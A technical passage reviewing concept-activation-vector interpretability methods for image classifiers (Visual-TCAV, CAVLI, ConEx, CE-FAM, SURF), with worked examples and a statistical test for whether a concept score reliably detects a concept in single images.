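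If activation space is organised by meaning, a vector for "cottage" should be more similar to one for "house" than to one for "trumpet". In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) tested this with concepts from knowledge graphs, which are databases of relations such as "a cottage is a kind of house". They report that concepts and their sub-concepts have similar concept activation vectors and regions, and call this direct evidence that networks and people organise concepts alike.

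Part of this similarity arises simply because the class "house" includes cottages. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of house, and each shifts activations by the same distance in a direction perpendicular to the others. The vector for "house" is the average of the four shifts, so its cosine with the "cottage" vector is 1/√4, or 0.5, even though the network represents cottages and tree houses as unrelated. Comparing "cottage" with "tree house" avoids this problem because neither class includes the other.

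Concepts can also have similar vectors because they appear in the same rooms, which probably explains why Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found similar vectors for "countertop" and "toilet". Vectors can be similar because one concept includes another, because the concepts share visual features, or because they appear in similar scenes. All three reasons are semantic in a broad sense. But a high cosine between two vectors doesn't show that images of either concept lie close together or score high on that concept's vector.

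### How the answer depends on the layer and the model

Mikriukov and colleagues provide the best comparison across layers. They clustered the vectors from all their categories together and measured purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Purity is 1 if every cluster contains vectors from only one category. Random groups of 50 vectors from 20 equally common categories would have a purity of a little over 0.1.

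| Network | Task | Middle layer | Deep layer | Last layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | Classification | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| EfficientNet | Classification | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ViT | Classification | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| SWIN | Classification | not tested | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| YOLOv5 | Detection | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| DETR | Detection | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

In all four classifiers, purity was highest in the last layer, as expected if activations become more organised by class towards the logits. Both detectors peaked earlier, perhaps because their later layers also represent where an object is. On Pascal, a simpler set of images, the highest purity was 0.72, again in SWIN's last layer. Since these vectors also depend on the background, purity probably understates how well the objects themselves are grouped.

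"Not semantically organised by class" is wrong as a general description of activation space. It is least accurate for the last layers of classifiers, on classes they were trained to recognise. It is more accurate for middle layers, where the clusters in *Beyond Scalars* tended to represent shapes, textures and parts of objects. In CLIP and similar models, the vectors of two images of the same class are often less similar than those of two images of different classes, but they still contain information about the class.

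Strong class organisation can also weaken semantic organisation. *Beyond Scalars* compared a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels with CLIP, DINO and a model trained to fill in missing parts of images. At layer 11, the three models trained without class labels placed related concepts near one another, with dogs and their relatives clearly grouped. The transformer trained on labels did this noticeably less. One suggested reason is that training pushes similar classes apart, as also happens in neural collapse, which helps a classifier avoid confusing them.

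This evidence comes from only four models, which had different training data, and relies on comparing maps of their clusters by eye. The label-trained model's late layers were the hardest to compress, so its map is the least reliable. Ponde and colleagues found that two classifiers trained on labels still placed cats closer to dogs than to cars. Training on labels therefore seems to weaken the finer semantic order but leave at least some of the broad order intact.

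## How should a concept be detected in a single image?

Before relying on a concept score for one photograph, you need to know what you want the score to establish and how often it is wrong on similar photographs.

Suppose someone says that a network labelled a photograph "zebra" because of the stripes. This is true only if three conditions hold:

- presence: the photograph contains stripes;
- representation: the network's activations for this photograph encode the stripes;
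- dependence: the "zebra" output would be different without that encoding.

A cosine can be evidence of presence and representation at most, because its formula doesn't include the network's output.

A concept can be present in an image without the network representing it. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) trained a network on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, each with a tag showing the letter C, T or Z in a coloured square. The network learned to recognise the C and T tags and labelled everything else "zebra", with or without a Z. It had not reliably learned the Z, even though the Z was present in the pictures. A network might also represent a concept without its output depending on it, for example if it encodes the stripes on a dog's scarf but they don't affect its "dog" output.

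### From a concept vector to a map and a contribution

Visual-TCAV tries to show where a network recognises a concept and how much the concept contributes to one prediction. It starts with a difference of means and averages it over all positions, which gives a vector p with one number per channel. A channel is one of the features that a convolutional layer computes at every position. If z_x is the activation vector at position x, the concept map is

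M_x = max(0, p · z_x).

The method then rescales the map using two bounds that are fixed for each concept. The upper bound u is a typical high value in the maps of images with the concept, and the lower bound ℓ is the same statistic for images without it. Values at or below ℓ become 0, values at or above u become 1, and the rest fall between 0 and 1. The lower bound corrects for the concept's baseline, which a raw cosine doesn't do.

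To measure the contribution to a class, the method raises all the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient of the class's logit. Multiplying each activation by its average gradient gives that activation's share of the rise in the logit. The method drops negative shares and rescales the others, so that they add up to 1 for the class whose logit rose most. The concept's attribution is then

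a = Σ M̂_x p̂_i A_(i,x), summed over all positions x and channels i,

where M̂ is the rescaled map, A_(i,x) is the share of channel i at position x, and p̂ is p with its negative entries set to zero and the rest divided by the largest.

For example, suppose a layer has two positions with activations (3, 1) and (1, 2), and p = (2, −1). The map values are 5 and 0. With bounds of 1 and 5, they become 1 and 0. If the shares are (0.4, 0.2) at the first position and (0.3, 0.1) at the second, the attribution is 0.4, because only the first channel at the first position counts.

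This credits channels directly and concepts only indirectly. If the first channel responds to both stripes and zigzags, and both concept vectors give it a large weight, both concepts can get credit for the same 0.4. De Santis and colleagues therefore warn against adding up the attributions of different concepts. Dropping negative shares also hides some reasons for a prediction. The network trained on tagged pictures chose "zebra" because the C and T tags were absent, and an attribution for something present in the picture can't show that.

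### Testing the map and the contribution

The main test used five networks, trained with tags on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images. De Santis and colleagues then gave each network 600 pictures with the wrong tags, such as taxis with a Z tag. The more a network's accuracy fell, the more it was relying on the tags. The attributions closely matched these results. For example, as accuracy on cucumbers fell, the T tag's attribution rose and the cucumber's fell. TCAV gave high scores to both objects and tags in the networks trained with tags, so it couldn't show which mattered more.

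This is good evidence about dependence, because the researchers changed the pictures themselves and could see the effect on the predictions. But the comparison is between averages over many images, and a bright square with a letter is much easier to isolate than most concepts.

In another test, more relevant to detection, De Santis and colleagues compared ways of rescaling the map for the network trained only on tagged images. They used 200 images with each tag and 200 images of the same class without it. The table gives the overlap between the map and the tag (1 is perfect) and the average map value on images without the tag, which should be 0.

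| How the map is rescaled | Overlap, C tag | Overlap, T tag | Value without C tag | Value without T tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds, typical high values | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Fixed bounds, maximum values | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Fixed bounds, mean values | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Each image's own minimum and maximum | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.441 | 0.267 |

Rescaling each image by its own range works almost as well as the best methods when the tag is present. But it also produces a bright map when the tag is absent, because every image's highest value becomes 1. Tests that use only images with the tag would miss this failure almost entirely.

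Visual-TCAV can also explain individual mistakes. When a ResNet labelled an ox "dalmatian", the "spotted" concept accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. This explanation is plausible, and painting out the spots would test it directly.

The method still works only if the concept vector represents the intended concept. If a "horse" vector actually represents grass, the map will highlight the pasture, and the attribution will measure the contribution of grass. The map makes this error visible, which a single cosine doesn't. But the map won't reveal that a "dog" vector actually represents fur, because it will still highlight the dog.

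### Overlap is weaker evidence than it looks

*CAVLI*, by Shukla, Bharati and Turk, tests whether a decision depends on a concept by checking whether the image regions linked to the concept are also the regions that matter for the decision. It divides an image into small patches of similar colour and makes many copies with random patches hidden. For each copy, it records the class output and that output's sensitivity to the concept vector, as in TCAV. Two linear models then estimate each patch's contribution, one to the output and the other to the sensitivity. The concept dependency score is the correlation between the two models' patch weights, multiplied by the sensitivity for the whole image.

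The score's sign is ambiguous. A correlation of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.5 give a score of 0.3, but so do −0.6 and −0.5. The concept regions are also based on sensitivity, not on how well the activations align with the concept. They show which patches make the output more sensitive to "striped", which may not be the striped patches. In the last layer before the logits, a logit's sensitivity is usually the same for every image, so hiding patches would reveal nothing about the concept.

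Even a correct overlap may not show which feature the network used. A golf ball's dimples and its round shape, for example, occupy the same patches.

The tests don't settle how well the method works on single images. Shukla and colleagues averaged the score over 100 zebra images for each of three networks and compared the averages with TCAV scores. They write that stripes scored highest in GoogleNet and ResNet, but their table shows grassland ahead, at 0.26 against 0.17 and 0.23. For the third network, the text puts grassland first and the table puts stripes first. They also trained a smile classifier on data in which women smiled more often than men. The average score was highest for smiling women (0.013) and lowest for smiling men (0.004), which fits the bias they had introduced. But these are four small averages with no measure of spread, so they provide little evidence about the score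 for any one face.

### Finding regions with segmentation or text

One way to keep the background out of a concept vector is to isolate the concept in each image before computing the activations. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically. A language model generates attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and an image model called GroundedSAM marks the matching regions. The concept vector is the mean activation of 100 regions with the concept minus the mean activation of 100 regions showing other concepts.

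ConEx then makes a concept map much like Visual-TCAV's and multiplies it by a map of how much each position contributed to the class output. It also hides the concept's region and uses the relative fall in the class probability as the concept's weight. A drop from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a weight of (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.25.

ConEx hides every position where the concept map is above its own average. Every non-uniform map has such positions, so ConEx can hide part of an image and record a drop even when the concept is absent. ConEx also lacks the lower bound that Visual-TCAV derives from images without the concept and uses to suppress weak responses.

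Elisha and colleagues test their concept vectors by averaging the cosine between each vector and new regions that contain its concept. For ResNet50, the average was 0.68, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for three older methods. But they don't report the cosines for regions without the concept. A vector close to the mean activation can have a high cosine with nearly every image, so a high average on regions that contain the concept isn't, alone, evidence that the vector detects it.

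The test on computer-drawn birds is more informative about dependence. It removes a part such as the beak or tail and checks whether the parts with the highest importance scores cause the largest drops in the logit. ConEx scored 0.64, the best of the six methods tested. This score is one half plus half the average rank correlation, so 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28, which means the importance scores order the parts better than chance but often wrongly.

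In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) train a small network, without using a probe set, to turn a classifier's activations into the vector that CLIP would give the same image. The concept score is the dot product of this vector and CLIP's vector for a phrase. To find the concept's region in the image, they measure how strongly each channel affects the score and sum the channels' activation maps, weighted by those effects. To measure the concept's contribution to the classification, they replace the most important channels with an average value and record how far the class probability falls.

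The regions were scored against hand-drawn masks, from 0 for a random region to 1 for the ideal one, and any score above 0.5 counted as a hit. A ResNet50 had a hit rate of 74.4% for the names of ImageNet classes and 14.9% for the more varied concepts in Broden, which include parts, colours and materials. Taking the best of four candidate regions raised the Broden rate to 24.7%, but choosing the best one requires the true mask, which isn't available for a new image.

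CE-FAM therefore locates whole objects fairly well but often fails on the attributes that concept explanations are meant to add. Only images with a mask of the concept were scored, so these figures don't include false alarms either. The method avoids the risk of a bad probe set but introduces the risk that CLIP scores the image wrongly, and Kuroki and Yamasaki note that prominent features tend to dominate CLIP's scores. They could judge the contributions only by looking at examples. In one, the network had mistaken an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, and "yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". Hiding the yellow patches corrected the prediction, which supports the explanation for that image.

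### Checking the vector itself

All these methods depend on what the vector or text score captures, so it makes sense to test that directly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose replacing ordinary classifier accuracy with three kinds of check.

Hard accuracy measures performance on examples where the usual clues mislead. For a "horse" vector, these could be empty pastures and horses indoors. A vector that detects grass instead of horses can do well on ordinary photographs but will fail on these.

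Segmentation scores compare the region that the vector responds to with a mask of the concept. They can show that a "boat" vector responds to water. They are less useful when the vector responds to the wrong feature inside the mask, such as fur for "dog".

Augmentation robustness measures whether the answer stays the same when an image is changed in ways that leave the concept intact. Replacing the background, for example, lowered the accuracy of the standard classifiers tested to about 55%.

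They find that translation invariance and spatial alignment consistently improve how well vectors capture their concepts. Translation invariance means that moving the concept within the image doesn't change the response, which rules out vectors for "striped on the left". Spatial alignment ties the response to where the concept appears, so the surroundings influence the vector less. They add that the best way to make a vector depends on the network and the concept. For instance, "foggy" has no clear outline, so a mask would help less than it does for "horse".

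They also cite earlier advice to look at images from across the whole range of scores, not just the highest. This easily improves on sorting pictures by score and viewing the top few, which never include the errors near the threshold that matter most for detection.

None of these checks tests dependence. A vector could find every horse perfectly in a network whose output ignores horses.

### Does the explanation account for the output?

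Researchers often test whether a model's output depends on a concept by deleting the concept and seeing whether the output changes. De Santis and colleagues did this for 49 concept-class pairs by removing the part of the activations that lies along the concept vector. Removing concepts with higher attributions generally caused larger drops in the logit. However, the test uses the same vector as the attribution, so a "horse" vector that actually represents grass could pass it.

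Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, identify two further problems with deletion. Setting values to zero may not remove the concept completely, or may remove other concepts with it. The result may also be unlike anything the network has processed before, so its output can change for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, a black patch that covers a zebra's stripes also adds a new feature to the image. Elisha and colleagues tried other fillings, such as blur and noise, and ConEx still outperformed other methods. This makes the ranking of methods more credible, but it doesn't show that the drop for any one concept is correct.

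Kumar and Ahuja instead ask whether the explanation is enough to reproduce the output. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the output for each class as

ŷ = Σ (importance of the concept for the class × the image's value for the concept).

Suppose an image has the values 3 for "striped" and 1 for "mane", and their importances for "zebra" are 2 and 1. The predicted logit is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If the network's actual logit is 12, the explanation leaves out much of what produced it. SURF compares the predicted and actual outputs for all classes, because an explanation can get the top class right and the others badly wrong.

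SURF was tested by replacing parts of a perfect explanation with random values. With random importances, its average error rose from 0 to 2.70, although the top class still matched 97.5% of the time. An older measure gave a perfect result with both the original and the random importances because it doesn't use them. Another measure trains a separate network to fill in what the explanation lacks. One version of it matched the top class 97.6% of the time with a fully random explanation but only 9.0% of the time with the perfect one.

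Kumar and Ahuja conclude that many visually convincing methods are not faithful. Their benchmark tests automatic concept discovery methods at the final layer, so it doesn't directly evaluate the methods above. But faithfulness is a useful standard for any list of concepts offered as the reason for a prediction. A list of the five highest cosines doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't include the concepts' importances and can't be used to predict any output.

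Reproducing the output isn't enough either. The network's own weight vector for "zebra" reproduces the zebra logit exactly, apart from a constant, but calling that vector "striped" would not make it represent stripes. The most direct evidence of dependence comes from changing the concept in the picture, as in the experiments with wrong tags and missing bird parts. In a photograph, one could paint out the stripes and make an equally large edit elsewhere as a control.

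### A test to run before trusting a score

The following test measures how well a score detects a concept's presence in an image. It works for a raw or centred cosine, the highest token score, a pattern vector's projection or a concept activation region. Suppose we want to detect railroad tracks in photographs of freight cars.

Testing whether a vector detects tracks starts with photographs of freight cars that were not used to make the vector. People label which photographs show tracks. All the photographs come from one class so that a vector that only detects freight cars will score no better than chance. If every image of a class contains the concept, as with zebras and stripes, the negatives can be edited images or images of a very similar class.

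The next step is to set aside some of the photographs and use them to choose a threshold for "railroad tracks". Each concept needs its own threshold, because baselines and spreads differ. Adjusting the threshold after seeing the scores of the remaining photographs will make the error rates look better than they are, so it should be final before then.

Then look for the concept's usual companions. Tracks often lie on gravel, so the negatives should include freight cars on gravel without visible tracks. Here are some invented results for 400 test photographs:

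| Freight-car photographs | Number | Flagged as showing tracks | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks visible | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| No tracks, gravel visible | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| No tracks, no gravel | 150 | 3 | 2% |

The score flags 90% of photographs with tracks (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 180 of the 200 without tracks, also 90% (its specificity). But nearly all the false alarms involve gravel. If half of the photographs without tracks had shown gravel, the false-alarm rate would have been 18% instead of 10%. Sensitivity should also be measured separately for photographs with and without gravel, since the score may miss tracks in snow if the vector partly represents gravel.

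Two further controls use other vectors. The random control repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of threshold, with about 100 vectors, each made after shuffling the labels in the probe set. If several of these vectors do nearly as well as the real one, the real vector's result is little evidence that it detects tracks. The correlated control uses a vector for "gravel" to detect tracks. If it reaches 85% sensitivity and specificity, gravel could account for most of the original score's success.

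The sensitivity and the false alarm rate should be reported with confidence intervals. With 180 of 200 correct, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is about 85 to 93%. With 17 false alarms in 50 gravel photographs, the interval for the false alarm rate is much wider, about 22 to 48%.

### Why rare concepts produce mostly false alarms

Even 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity can make a poor detector when the concept is rare. Suppose 5% of a collection of 10,000 photographs show the concept, and the error rates are the same as in the test:

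| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Concept absent | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,400 detections, 950 (about 68%) are false. The detector is wrong on only 10% of photographs with the concept and 10% of those without it, but there are 19 times as many without it. Its overall accuracy is 90%, lower than the 95% from always answering "absent".

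The test set of freight cars hides this problem because half of its photographs show tracks. The share of false detections depends heavily on how common the concept is:

| Share of images with the concept | Share of detections that are false |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 31% | 20% |
| 15% | 39% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 1% | 92% |

The middle rows are realistic for concepts chosen to suit a class. ConEx keeps a concept if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images, and on ImageNet its concepts appear in an average of 31% of them. In a general collection, where most images belong to other classes, many of these concepts would be much rarer.

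A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more images with the concept. If the concept appears in 5% of images, a detector with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.5% to keep false alarms to 10% of its detections. Confirming that specificity takes a large test set. If the detector raised no false alarms on 200 images without the concept, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence would take about 600 such images with no false alarms.

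The 90% detector can still be useful for searching. Someone who checked its 1,400 detections by hand would find 450 of the 500 photographs with the concept, without looking at the other 8,600. But if an explanation of one prediction relies on a single unchecked detection, the concept is probably absent from that photograph.
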